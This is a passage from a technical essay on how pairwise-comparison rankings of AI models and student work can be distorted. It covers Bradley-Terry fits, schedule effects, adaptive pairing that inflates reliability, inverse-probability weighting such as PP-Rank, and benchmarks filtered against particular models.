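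The main theorem is that if the true log-odds are not differences between scores, at least two schedules give different scores. The proof uses schedules with just enough pairs to link all the systems, so that only one path of comparisons connects any two. The fit can then match every observed pairing exactly, and the gap between two systems' scores is the sum of the log-odds along their path. If two possible paths between the same systems have different sums, an evaluator can get either gap by choosing which path to schedule.

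Suppose the true log-odds are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 0.5 for A over C. These correspond to win rates of 73%, 73% and 62%. An evaluator with unlimited data gets the following scores, with the lowest set to zero.

| Pairs compared | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and A–C | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | A, C, B |
| A–B and B–C | 2 | 1 | 0 | A, B, C |
| A–C and B–C | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | B, A, C |
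| All three equally | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | A, B, C |

The first schedule ranks C above B, although B beats C 73% of the time. The third ranks B above A, although A beats B also 73% of the time. For each of the three schedules with a missing pair, the scores fit the data perfectly, so no test of the collected comparisons could detect the error.

C can still rank above B when the schedule includes some B–C comparisons. If A–B and A–C each take half of the remaining comparisons, C ranks above B whenever B–C makes up less than about 10.5% of the total. This could easily happen when two weaker systems are mostly compared with a popular leader and seldom with each other.

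Paths can disagree this much even in data that look fairly orderly. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan propose a measure that compares the part of the log-odds that no scores can explain with the part that scores can. Values below 1 mean that the explainable part is larger. Here the value is about 0.81, which they would class as predominantly transitive, yet different schedules can produce three different orders.

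*Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (Spearing, Tawn and colleagues, 2023) describes the extreme case, a game of rock-paper-scissors among three players, one who always plays rock, one paper and one scissors. If all pairs meet equally often, the players fairly get equal scores, but the scores predict a 50% win rate for every pair, when in fact the same player always wins. If rock meets scissors more often than the other pairs meet, rock comes first. If they meet twice as often as each other pair, rock leads paper by about 73 Elo points, even though it loses every match against paper.

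### Which schedules preserve the order

Whether a schedule can reverse an order depends on how regular the win rates are. Weak transitivity means that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Strong transitivity also requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The example with log-odds of 1, 1 and 0.5 is weakly but not strongly transitive, because A beats C only 62% of the time. The earlier three-system reversal is also only weakly transitive, because A narrowly beat B and C but B won nearly all of its disputes with C.

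Bradley-Terry implies strong transitivity, but the reverse isn't true. Strong transitivity requires only that A beat C at least as often as A beats B, whereas Bradley-Terry fixes the exact rate.

In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) prove that with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, Bradley-Terry ranks systems by their average win rate. If the true win rates are strongly transitive, a stronger system does at least as well against every opponent as a weaker one does, so the average gives the right order, but it may not if the win rates are only weakly transitive.

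The proof also covers some unequal schedules. Suppose each system has its own popularity, and any two systems meet with a frequency proportional to the product of their popularities. Bradley-Terry then ranks all systems by their win rate against one common mix of opponents, in which popular systems count for more. Under strong transitivity, any such mix gives the right order. Unequal popularity is therefore much less of a threat to the ranking than a schedule that gives different systems different kinds of opponents.

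Arena's schedule is not harmless in this way, because it matched strong models with strong opponents more often than random pairing would. Tang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.37 between the ratings of the two models in an Arena vote.

Even when strong transitivity holds, an arbitrary schedule can lead the scores to rank players in the wrong order. Tang and colleagues give an example with five players, in which player 2 beats player 3 60% of the time and does at least as well as player 3 against everyone else. The scores they report correspond to a schedule with only four pairings: 1 against 2, 2 against 4, 4 against 5, and 3 against 5. Player 3 gets a high score for beating player 5 in 99% of their games. Player 2 would do the same but never meets player 5, and beats player 4 only 70% of the time. The fit gives player 3 a score of 4.60 and player 2 a score of 0.89, which implies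 that player 3 would win 98% of the games between them, whereas the true figure is 40%.

Tang and colleagues then simulated 10,000 games and resampled them to get intervals for the scores. The interval was 0.72 to 1.17 for player 2 and 4.18 to 4.68 for player 3. Such intervals measure only how much the scores would vary if the same schedule were repeated, so they can be narrow even when the ranking is wrong.

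An equal schedule isn't neutral either, because a system's average win rate depends on which other systems are in the ranking. In the example with log-odds of 1, 1 and 0.5, an equal schedule puts B above C. If the evaluator adds four exact copies of A, B averages 34.6% against the other six systems and C averages 35.9%, so C ranks above B although neither has changed. Closely related systems, such as the Skywork reward models, could have a similar effect.

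### Does Bradley-Terry fit Arena's votes?

These reversals would matter little if real comparisons followed the Bradley-Terry model closely. Tang and colleagues tested whether they do on eight datasets, including 1.49 million Arena votes on 129 AI models. Their test adds information to the Bradley-Terry model and checks whether its predictions improve by more than chance would allow. Adding ratings fitted to half of the votes did not detectably improve the fit on the other half, but adding a richer description of each AI model, which can represent cycles such as rock-paper-scissors, did.

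They then ran a version of the test suited to schedules that react to earlier results, using each AI model's Elo rating just before the vote as the extra information. If a Bradley-Terry model with fixed scores were true, the test statistic would average about 2. It was 872 with one step size and 819 with another, and the probability of such a result by chance is below one in ten billion. This rejects the Bradley-Terry model with fixed scores, but cycles may not be the reason. Recent ratings would also improve the predictions if Arena's users or their prompts changed over time.

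With so many votes, a test can detect a very small misfit, so the size of the misfit matters more than the p-value. Tang and colleagues compared how well several methods predict each vote from the votes before it. They measured average log loss, which is lower for better predictions and 0.693 for always predicting 50%. Elo, which gives each model a single score, had a loss of 0.6607. A method that uses each pair's own record instead of scores had a loss of 0.6619, even though it can represent any pattern of wins among the 8,256 pairs. A method that gives each model several numbers had a loss of 0.6611. On this evidence, an Arena user who wants to predict the next vote has no reason to give up single scores.

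Bakshi and colleagues found something similar on their larger set of Arena votes. For each pair with at least three shared opponents, they compared the direct log-odds with the log-odds implied by those opponents. If the Bradley-Terry model is right, the direct log-odds should rise with the implied log-odds at a slope of 1. The slope was 0.99 for unrelated models and 1.28 for versions of the same model, which fits the exaggerated gaps between related models that the study also measured in other ways. Individual pairs may still depart from the model even when the average slope is near 1. Votes varied around the fitted model about 1.7 times as much as chance alone would explain.

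This is the best practical defence of Bradley-Terry rankings, and it is convincing for large differences between models but weaker for small ones. If two models are evenly matched, predicting 52% instead of 50% adds only 0.0008 to the log loss, but those two percentage points equal about 14 Elo points, enough to swap neighbours on a crowded leaderboard. The loss is also an average over the votes that Arena collected, so pairs that are rarely compared hardly affect it. And good predictions on Arena, where users choose the prompts, don't show that the Bradley-Terry model fits items chosen to make two systems disagree.

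Evaluators can run similar checks on their own data. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) fits a Bradley-Terry model to comparisons judged by a language model, then tests whether the fitted model predicts held-out comparisons worse than the observed win rates do. Discarding sets of comparisons with many cycles reduced the number of misfit warnings. But this also discards evidence against the model, so a better fit to the remaining comparisons doesn't show that the model describes the full data. Where the misfit persists, the paper interprets the ranking as "a score-based projection of the retained comparisons", not as a true order of preference.

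### Correcting for an unequal schedule

If an evaluator knows how likely each pair was to meet, weighting can undo the effect of the schedule. Sargent and colleagues weight each vote by one over the probability that the platform would choose that pair. A vote gets a weight of 20 if its pair had a 5% chance of being chosen, and 2 if the chance was 50%. With enough data, the fitted scores then approach those that an equal schedule would give, even when the statistical model is misspecified. Moondra and colleagues weight Arena's votes in a similar way, following *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the platform.

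Weighting the votes to correct for the schedule makes the scores noisier, because a few votes on a rare pair can carry great weight. It also can't correct for a pair that is never compared, since there are no votes to weight. Sargent and colleagues use a language model's predictions to reduce the noise, but they prove that unless those predictions are perfect, the platform must keep sampling some pairs at random.

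Weighting also works only because Arena picks the models after the prompt arrives. In Sargent and colleagues' set-up, users send prompts from a fixed population, and the platform then picks two models for each prompt. Every pair can therefore meet on every kind of prompt, and each pair's votes can be suitably weighted to estimate its win rate over the same population of prompts.

### When every pair has its own items

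In a maximum discrepancy competition, the evaluator reverses this order, picking two systems first and then the items for them. Even when every pair gets the same number of items, as in the reward-model competition, the items for one pair can differ in subject, difficulty and type of error from those for another. Each pair's results therefore reflect both the systems and the items found for them.

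One way to write this is to add a term $\theta_{ij}$ for each pair, so that the log-odds of $i$ beating $j$ are

$$s_i-s_j+\theta_{ij}.$$

Spearing and colleagues use this formula for baseball, where $\theta_{ij}$ represents one team's tactical advantage over another. In a discrepancy competition, $\theta_{ij}$ would also include the effect of the items chosen for the pair. With ten reward models, there are 54 unknowns (9 free scores and 45 pair terms) but only 45 win rates to determine them. Spearing and colleagues prove that the scores of $n$ systems can be recovered only if the analyst fixes at least $n-1$ of the pair terms in advance, for pairs that link all the systems. Collecting more items of the same kind makes the 45 win rates more precise but doesn't increase their number.

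Suppose the log-odds of 1, 1 and 0.5 come from a competition in which each pair had its own items. If the items for A's two pairings were representative, so that $\theta_{AB}$ and $\theta_{AC}$ are zero, then C is better than B, and B beat C only because their items favoured B. If the items for B's pairings were representative, B is better than C. If the items for C's pairings were representative, B is better than A. All three accounts fit the results exactly, as does the claim that the systems are equally good and the items produced every difference.

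A Bradley-Terry fit doesn't resolve this uncertainty because it leaves out the pair terms, whose effects end up partly in the scores and partly in the misfit. When every pair has the same number of items, the fit still ranks the systems by average win rate, but a system's win rate against each opponent comes from a different population of items. The top reward model's average therefore combines nine populations, and adding an eleventh model would add another to every existing model's score.

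Repeating the competition, as Luo and colleagues did, can't separate the effects either, because the same search applied to the same two models will tend to find the same kind of item each time. If one model's largest discrepancies with a certain rival usually come from long answers, they will probably do so in every run.

Weighting by the probability of selection also fails here, because it can correct for items that are selected too rarely but not for items that are never selected. For a given pair, the search always selects exactly the ten items with the largest discrepancy, so every other item has a selection probability of zero.

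Further assumptions can make the problem solvable. Spearing and colleagues sort the pair terms into a small number of levels, and their model predicted held-out baseball results better than Bradley-Terry in all nine seasons they studied. Bakshi and colleagues note that a separate effect for every pair of language models can't be told apart from the scores without one extra parameter per pair, so they tied their factors to family relationships, which they assigned before looking at any votes. An evaluator of reward models could similarly tie the pair terms to the subject or length of the selected items, but the scores would then depend on choosing the right features.

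For reward models, the evaluator can use a simpler remedy and check all ten models against each of the 450 verdicts, as with random items. Every model would then face the same items, so differences in how items were chosen for each pair would no longer distort the comparison. The accuracies would still describe 450 unusually contentious items, and for each model, 90 of these came from searches for its own disagreements with other models.

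## Adaptive pairing, bias and overstated reliability

An evaluator can also choose each new pair of systems based on earlier verdicts. This adaptive pairing usually matches systems of similar strength, because a comparison with a predictable result adds little information.

The Bradley-Terry model makes this exact. If one system beats another with probability $p$, a single comparison carries

$$I=p(1-p)$$

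units of information about the gap between their scores, and $m$ such comparisons give the gap a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{mI}$. The information peaks at 0.25 when the odds are even. At odds of 2 to 1 it is still 0.22, but at 9 to 1 it falls to 0.09. An evaluator therefore needs about 28 comparisons at odds of 9 to 1 to measure a gap as precisely as ten comparisons at even odds would.

This formula ignores how much the evaluator already knows about the two systems. The method in Glickman and Jensen's *Adaptive Paired Comparison Design* (2005) accounts for this. It starts from a probability distribution over the players' strengths and chooses the pairings whose results are expected to change that distribution most. It quantifies the change with Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. An even match between two players with well-established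 strengths would change the distribution only slightly, so it ranks below an even match between two newcomers.

### Adaptive comparative judgement

Educational testers tried adaptive pairing on a large scale well before AI leaderboards existed. In comparative judgement, examiners choose the better of two pieces of student work, and a Bradley-Terry fit turns their choices into scores. According to *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021), a project at Goldsmiths, University of London, developed the adaptive version between 2004 and 2010. Its software ran the first four rounds as a Swiss tournament, pairing pieces with the same number of wins. It then re-estimated the scores after every round and looked for pairs whose scores were about 0.67 apart, which gives the higher-scored piece odds of about 2 to 1 of being chosen.

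In the Goldsmiths project's main trial, 28 judges made 3,416 comparisons of 357 design portfolios. This was less than 6% of the possible pairs, yet the reported reliability was 0.95. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, reported 0.97 for 564 geography essays. These figures looked remarkable. Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer, in *The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm*, cite a review of earlier studies in which a reliability of 0.90 took 37 comparisons per script, about twice as many as in the Goldsmiths trial.

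The figure in question is the scale separation reliability,

$$R=\frac{S^2-E^2}{S^2},$$

where $S$ is the standard deviation of the estimated scores and $E^2$ is their average squared standard error. In the Goldsmiths trial, $S$ was about 3 and $E$ about 0.67, which gives $(9-0.45)/9=0.95$. Testers read $R$ as the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in quality. They can check it only in a simulation, where they set the true scores themselves. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) uses the squared correlation between true and estimated scores as the benchmark.

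Tom Bramley, a researcher at Cambridge Assessment, simulated adaptive judging in 2015 and found that adaptive pairing can produce a reliability coefficient above 0.8 even from random data (summarised in Bramley and Wheadon, 2015, *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*). The correct value would be zero, because random verdicts contain no information about quality.

### How luck stretches the scale

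Suppose A, B, C and D are equally good, and the evaluator compares only neighbours in the provisional order. Each pair of neighbours is compared six times, and by luck the higher-placed system wins 4–2 in every pair. Every estimated gap between neighbours is then $\ln 2$, so A leads D by $3\ln 2$, or about 361 Elo points, which implies odds of 8 to 1 that A beats D.

If A and D played each other six times, the most likely result would be 3–3. Adding that result to the data would shrink A's lead over D to about 88 Elo points. But a rule that favours even matches is unlikely to pair them, because the predicted odds of 8 to 1 make their match seem only 40% as informative as an even one. The wrong prediction therefore makes the matches that would correct it less likely to be played.

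Verhavert and colleagues describe the same mechanism in comparative judgement. Early scores are based on only a few verdicts, and pairing by those scores makes contradictory results less likely. The scores spread out too far, which raises $S$. If the typical standard error is 0.6, for example, stretching the standard deviation from 1.5 to 4.6 raises the coefficient from 0.84 to 0.98 without making the order more accurate.

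This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that selection in an adaptive test is ignorable. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, show that the same principle applies to adaptive pairing. A given set of results produces the same fitted scores whether the pairing was random or adaptive, but adaptive pairing makes results that produce extreme scores more likely.

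Coin tosses show how this can happen. Someone who tosses a fair coin a fixed number of times and records the share of heads will get 50% on average. Someone who stops at the first head will record 100% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time, and so on, averaging about 69%. The share of heads is the best-fitting estimate of the coin's chance of landing heads in both cases, but it is biased in the second.

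Computerised adaptive tests largely avoid the problem because testers have already calibrated each question on several hundred students, so one student's lucky answer can't change the question's difficulty. In adaptive comparative judgement, both scripts have uncertain scores, so a lucky script can gain further credit for beating another lucky script.

### The same essays judged both ways

Alastair Pollitt, who had developed the adaptive method, objected that the simulations did not represent real judging. Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, therefore collected real judgements of 150 English essays from a school examination. One group of examiners judged adaptively chosen pairs, with about 14 comparisons per essay, and another judged random pairs, with about 13. The first group also compared 20 of the essays in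 nearly all possible pairs, which let the researchers estimate how much adaptive pairing had inflated the spread of scores.

The adaptive study had a reliability of 0.97, and the random study had a reliability of 0.72. After correction for the stretching, the adaptive figure fell to 0.84. Adaptive pairing may therefore have improved reliability, but about half of the apparent gain was an artefact. The first report of the study gave slightly different figures, 0.82 for the corrected adaptive reliability and 0.70 for random pairing.

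Adaptive pairing did not improve the scores' correlation with outside measures. The scores from random pairing correlated slightly better with the Principal Examiner's marks, both for the same essay and for a different one. In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, Benton and Gallacher compared both sets of scores with the students' other results. The correlation with English coursework was 0.512 for adaptive pairing and 0.572 for random pairing. With English literature results, it was 0.578 for adaptive pairing and 0.611 for random pairing.

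If reliability had risen from 0.72 to 0.97, correlations with outside measures should have risen by a factor of about $\sqrt{0.97/0.72}$, or 1.16. Multiplying the two correlations for random pairing by this factor gives about 0.66 and 0.71, well above the actual correlations for adaptive pairing. With only 128 and 121 students, the differences between the two methods are too small to show that adaptive pairing made the scores worse. But the results are good evidence that 0.97 was too high, as Benton and Gallacher also conclude.

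### Penalties and the bootstrap

Hamilton and Tawn tested whether a better way of fitting the scores could remove the bias. They simulated assessments of 100 objects over 20 rounds, comparing each object once per round. The true scores had a standard deviation of 2 and followed one of three distributions: normal, two-peaked or skewed. For each distribution, they simulated 1,000 assessments with random pairing and 1,000 with Swiss pairing, and fitted the results with four different penalties on extreme scores.

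- The $\epsilon$-adjustment moves each object's win total slightly towards half of its comparisons. It is the default in software that many comparative judgement studies rely on.
- The $\alpha$-adjustment adds a small fraction of a win to both sides of every possible pair, including pairs that never met.
- The dummy method gives every object a quarter of a win and a quarter of a loss against an imaginary average opponent.
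- Firth's method, from 1993, derives its adjustment from the information in the comparisons and has no constant to choose.

All four methods had only a small bias with random pairing. With Swiss pairing, they all scored strong objects too high and weak ones too low, but the bias was much smaller with the $\alpha$-adjustment. It was also the only method whose scores had about the right standard deviation.

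Adaptive pairing weakens the other penalties because it keeps each script's win total near half of its comparisons. A strong script that meets mostly strong opponents might win only 12 of 20 comparisons. With $\epsilon=0.3$, the $\epsilon$-adjustment then subtracts only $0.3\times(2\times0.6-1)$, or 0.06 of a win. The $\alpha$-adjustment instead depends on the script's predicted win rate against all the others. If that rate is 95%, the adjustment subtracts $0.3\times(2\times0.95-1)$, or 0.27 of a win.

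The penalties also gave very different results for Vitello and Bramley's essays. The table shows the standard deviation of the fitted scores. The last column combines all the comparisons, about 31 per essay.

| Fitting method | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | All data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.60 | none | 1.52 |
| Firth | 4.02 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| $\epsilon$-adjustment, 0.3 | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
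| Dummy opponent | 2.59 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
| $\alpha$-adjustment, 0.3 | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| $\alpha$-adjustment, 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

Without a penalty, the adaptive study's scores were three times as spread out as those from the combined data. The random study has no figure in that row because eight essays won or lost every comparison. An $\alpha$ of 0.5 brings the adaptive scores into line with the combined data but seems to compress the random scores too much, so no single penalty suits every pairing rule.

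Hamilton and Tawn propose estimating the bias with a bootstrap. The analyst fits the scores, treats them as the truth, and simulates the whole assessment many times with the same pairing rule. If a script with a fitted score of 3.0 averages 3.6 in the simulations, the procedure seems to add 0.6, so the corrected score is 2.4. With 40 simulations for each assessment, the correction brought the bias under Swiss pairing close to zero, whichever penalty they started with.

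The bootstrap requires the exact pairing rule. Hamilton and Tawn couldn't apply it to the essays because the adaptive algorithm's specification wasn't available. The bootstrap also assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is true. The model was true in their simulated data, so good results there don't show that the bootstrap would work when the model is misspecified.

### Did later algorithms fix the problem?

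The company running the Goldsmiths software accepted that its algorithm could overstate reliability. It had seen the problem when two teams judged the same essays for the International Baccalaureate. The reliability coefficient was 0.95, but the two teams' rankings correlated at only 0.64. In two earlier studies of mathematics, the coefficients were around 0.9 and the two rankings correlated at 0.86 and 0.87, so the size of the problem varies.

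Kimbell describes a fix that Rangel-Smith and Lynch proposed in 2018. The software should pair scripts at least 1.5 points apart and run at least 15 rounds before anyone trusts the coefficient. With a minimum gap of 2.5 points, 12 rounds would be enough. When Kimbell put this to Bramley in 2020, Bramley thought the 1.5-point gap sensible and agreed that 15 rounds would then remove the inflation. But he asked whether adaptive pairing was still worth using when random pairing gives a secure result only a little more slowly.

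The information formula suggests that this objection is strong. Two scripts 1.5 points apart give 0.149 units of information per comparison. If the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.9, which Bramley considered realistic, random pairs give about 0.125 on average. The original rule, with its gap of 0.67, gave 0.224. The fix therefore loses most of the original rule's advantage over random pairing. Pairs 2.5 points apart give only 0.070, which is less than random pairs give.

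The software's current owner has adopted the fix, and RM Compare's *Tackling Reliability in Adaptive Comparative Judgement* tells users that the results are now both efficient and reliable. But Kimbell's evidence for the fix comes from simulations, and the company has an obvious interest in the fix working. Other researchers are still looking for better pairing rules. *D-optimal adaptive comparative judgment* says that existing adaptive algorithms often lack a formal foundation and derives one from the theory of experimental design.

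Verhavert and colleagues remove the cause of the inflation by calibrating a reference set of scripts with non-adaptive pairing and then fixing its scores. They compare each new script only with reference scripts, chosen adaptively to be close to it in quality, so a lucky result can't change the reference script's score. They report that this needs fewer comparisons than non-adaptive pairing without increasing the spread of scores. An evaluator could add a new language model to a leaderboard in the same way, by holding the scores of established models fixed.

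### Reliable rankings of the wrong thing

The International Baccalaureate study shows why repeating an assessment is a better check than calculating a coefficient from one run. If luck had spread out the scores, a second team would be unlikely to reproduce them. But two teams that both favour long essays would agree closely whether or not length is a sign of quality.

The same limit applies to rankings from maximum discrepancy competitions. A rough calculation from the scores Luo and colleagues published gives their ranking of ten reward models a reliability of about 0.94. Adaptive pairing can't have inflated this figure, because they fixed their schedule in advance. But the figure, like their five repeated runs, shows only that the order is reproducible, not that it holds for ordinary items.

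Vitello and Bramley could check more than the reliability coefficient because they had marks from outside the comparisons. An evaluator of reward models could make a similar check by measuring each model's accuracy on a random sample of items. If those results contradicted the discrepancy ranking, a reliability of 0.94 would be no reason to prefer that ranking as a guide to average accuracy.

### Weighting votes by their chance of selection

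On a leaderboard with thousands of votes per model, luck in the early rounds matters less. Misspecification becomes the greater concern. The remedy that Sargent and colleagues use, the weighting from the previous section, also works when the pairing reacts to earlier votes. Statisticians call it inverse-probability weighting. For every system $k$, the fitted scores must satisfy

$$\sum_t \frac{y_t-p_t}{\pi_t}=0,$$

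where the sum covers all votes involving $k$. Here $y_t$ is 1 if $k$ won and 0 if it lost, $p_t$ is the fitted probability that $k$ wins, and $\pi_t$ is the probability with which the platform chose that pair. The probabilities may change after every vote, as long as the platform records them. The target, in which every pair counts equally, stays the same throughout.

Their full method, PP-Rank, adds predictions from a language model acting as a judge. Suppose people prefer A to B on 60% of the prompts on which they compared the two. The judge predicts 68% for those prompts and 70% for a much larger collection without votes. The judge clearly favours A too much, but the difference between its two figures suggests that the voted prompts happened to suit A slightly less than usual. For a single pair, the corrected estimate is

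$$\hat q=\bar y+\lambda\left(\bar f_{\text{all}}-\bar f_{\text{voted}}\right),$$

where $\bar y$ is the win rate among human votes and the two $\bar f$ terms are the judge's average predictions. If $\lambda=1$, the estimate is $60+(70-68)$, or 62%. A constant bias in the judge cancels out because it affects both predictions equally.

PP-Rank applies this correction to the score equations and estimates $\lambda$ from the data. In simulations, $\lambda$ approached 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. With enough votes, adding the judge never increases the total variance of the scores, and a good judge can greatly reduce it.

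### How well PP-Rank works

Sargent and colleagues tested the method on ten language models, using real prompts and responses. Each trial had 10,000 votes, 90% of them on pairs among the current top five models and the rest on random pairs. For each of the 45 pairs of models, they calculated an interval meant to contain the true score gap in 90% of trials. Without weighting, the worst interval contained the true gap in only 40% of trials. With weighting, the worst interval contained it in 88% of trials, with or without the judge's predictions. When the judge's predictions were used alone, the worst interval contained it in 0% of trials.

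A rule that favours pairing models with close scores, much as adaptive comparative judgement does, produced nearly the same contrast. The interval with the worst coverage contained the true gap in 50% of trials without weighting and in 88% with PP-Rank.

Using the judge reduced the average squared error of the scores by 36% compared with weighted votes alone. It also raised the share of trials that recovered the exact order of all ten models from 29% to 36%, so even with the judge and 10,000 votes, most rankings contained an error.

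These results also bear on Bramley's question of whether adaptive pairing is worth it. When the aim was only to find the best model, random pairing identified it with the required confidence in 38% of trials. Adaptive pairing focused on the models still in contention for first place raised this to 52%, and PP-Rank with the same pairing reached 74%. Adaptive pairing can therefore clearly help when the evaluator has a narrow question and accounts for how the pairs were chosen.

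However, the "human" votes in this experiment came from a reward model, because the dataset has no human preferences between pairs of responses. The judge combined the scores of ten language models, and it may agree more with a reward model than with people. If so, PP-Rank would gain less from the same judge on a leaderboard where people vote.

### Why some random pairing must continue

A good judge reduces the need for random pairing, which can save money. Sargent and colleagues simulated four models priced from \$0.07 to \$40 per million tokens, with a rule that preferred the cheapest pair. With a judge that gave the true preference probabilities, PP-Rank cut the cost by 53% without losing precision. The saving was 14% with a middling judge and 0.2% with an uninformative one.

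Random pairing can stop altogether only if the judge predicts every human vote perfectly. In that case, the human votes and the judge's predictions for them cancel, and the judge's predictions on the other prompts are enough. Real votes vary from person to person, so even an excellent judge can't predict them all.

Sargent and colleagues prove that, for any weaker judge, the platform can't let a pair's chance of selection fall to zero and still estimate its win rate with the usual precision. Normally the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the total number of votes. If a pair always has a 1% chance of selection, it gets about 100 of the first 10,000 votes and 10,000 of the first million. The standard error of an even win rate then falls from 5 percentage points to 0.5. If the chance of selection keeps shrinking so that the pair has only 1,000 votes after a million, the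 standard error is still 1.6 points. The estimate may still improve, but more slowly than $1/\sqrt{T}$, and no fixed judge can restore that rate.

*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) proves that its adaptive method converges on the true scores, but the proof requires the method to keep choosing some pairs at random.

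PP-Rank's intervals are valid at a time the evaluator fixes in advance. Someone who keeps checking a leaderboard and stops as soon as one model seems clearly ahead is more likely to be misled by luck. For example, ten evenly spaced checks with an ordinary 5% test raise the chance of at least one false alarm to about 19%. For continuous monitoring, Sargent and colleagues point to work by Gu, Sun, Gang and Xia (2026) on "anytime-valid" ranking under adaptive pairing. Such methods keep the overall error rate below the stated level no matter how often the evaluator looks or when the voting stops.

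## Benchmarks filtered against particular models

Some benchmarks use one-sided selection, keeping only items that a particular model, or a small panel of models, got wrong. In the earlier pool of 1,000 items, keeping only the 100 that A fails gives A 0%, B 90% and C 71%, although A is the most accurate of the three. Keeping only the 110 that B fails gives A 91% and B 0%, and C scores only 1% because it gets almost the same items right as B.

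### Chance failures and false recovery

Language models often answer the same question differently on different runs, so some of the failures that a filter selects are due to chance. Suppose a model always gets 740 of 1,000 questions right, always gets 60 wrong, and gets each of the other 200 right half the time. In one run it will miss the 60 and about 100 of the 200, or about 160 in total. If an evaluator keeps only those 160 questions and runs the same model on them again, the model will get about 50 right and score about 31%.

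The model's score has risen from 0% to 31% without the model improving. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When an evaluator selects results that were bad partly by chance, the next results are better on average because the bad luck doesn't carry over. If a company renamed the model and released it as a new version, that version would also score 31%, and the company could easily mistake this for progress.

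Let $p$ be the model's chance of getting a given item right, $\bar p$ its average over the pool, and $\operatorname{Var}(p)$ its variance from item to item. The expected score when the model repeats the items it failed once is

$$\frac{E[p(1-p)]}{E[1-p]}=\bar p-\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{1-\bar p}.$$

If every item has the same $p$, the variance is zero and the model's score recovers completely, because all its failures were luck. If every $p$ is either 0 or 1, the model scores zero again. An evaluator can move towards the second case by running the filter model several times. Keeping only the questions that the model above fails four times in a row would leave about 72 questions, on which it would score about 9% in a fifth run.

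Running the model again removes the bad luck from its score, but the test is still unusually hard for it, because the 60 questions it can't answer were 6% of the pool and are 37.5% of the test. A different model that is also right 84% of the time, but whose errors are unrelated to the first model's, would score about 84% on the same 160 questions.

### From SWAG to Dynabench

Researchers began filtering benchmarks against models to remove questions that the models could answer by a shortcut. *SWAG* (2018) introduced adversarial filtering for a set of 113,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. People who write wrong answers tend to leave stylistic clues, and the method used a committee of models to detect and remove them. *HellaSwag* (2019) repeated this with stronger models and proposed that benchmarks evolve along with the models they test.

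*Adversarial NLI* (2019), usually called ANLI, tests natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Human annotators wrote examples that a model would get wrong, over three rounds of increasing difficulty. *Dynabench* (2021) turned this procedure into a platform for several tasks, aiming to replace fixed tests with ones that keep changing.

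*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) objects that examples written to fool a particular model depend directly on that model. Rare events may be overrepresented, and annotators may keep returning to the few weaknesses they have found. Such a set is good evidence that those weaknesses exist, but the score on it isn't an estimate of how often they matter.

### Fairness to the adversary

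Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested how much the choice of filter model matters. They filtered four existing datasets, using each of 18 pretrained models in turn as the filter model, or adversary. Two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, test natural language inference, and the other two contain multiple-choice questions that need common sense.

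Phang and colleagues filtered examples with a version of an algorithm called AFLite. It trains many simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representations of random parts of the training data, removes the test examples that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats the process on what is left. They trained the models they were ranking separately from the adversaries and averaged the results over several training and filtering runs, so the filter models' low scores can't just be due to bad luck in a single run.

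Stronger adversaries made the tests harder for nearly every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. The order of the models also changed from one adversary to the next. When the adversary and the ranked model came from the same pretrained model, the ranked model usually fell several places and never rose. The only exceptions to the fall were the weakest models, which were already at the bottom of the ranking.

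Noise could also explain some of the instability in the rankings. After heavy filtering of MNLI and SNLI, all the models scored between about 35% and 45%, so a few answers could move a model several places. On the two common-sense datasets, where scores stayed further above chance, the stronger models still tended to rank higher. But if noise were the only cause, models would sometimes rise when the dataset was filtered against them. They consistently fell, which is good evidence that this filtering puts a model at a real disadvantage.

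Phang and colleagues found signs of the same handicap in ANLI. RoBERTa-Large, the adversary in the second and third rounds, scored well below chance on them, while most other models scored at about chance. The annotators had collected questions that RoBERTa-Large tended to get wrong, so its score doesn't mean that it understands less than a model that guesses at random.

The filter also favoured examples whose labels people disagreed about. Five people had labelled each MNLI and SNLI example, and the stronger the adversary, the lower their agreement on the examples that remained. Labelling errors can produce this pattern. If 2% of a test's 10,000 labels are wrong, and a model is right on 95% of the correctly labelled examples, it fails 490 of those and nearly all of the 200 mislabelled ones, so about 29% of the filtered test is mislabelled. With a model that is right on 99%, the figure is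 67%. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether their low-agreement examples were mislabelled, ambiguous or just difficult.

### Humanity's Last Exam and Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, is the best-known recent benchmark of this kind. Before contributors could submit a question, software tested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. It also tested questions without images on o1-mini and o1-preview. Every model had to fail for a question to pass, but on multiple-choice questions one model could answer correctly, since it might have guessed. Out of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions passed and went on to human reviewers.

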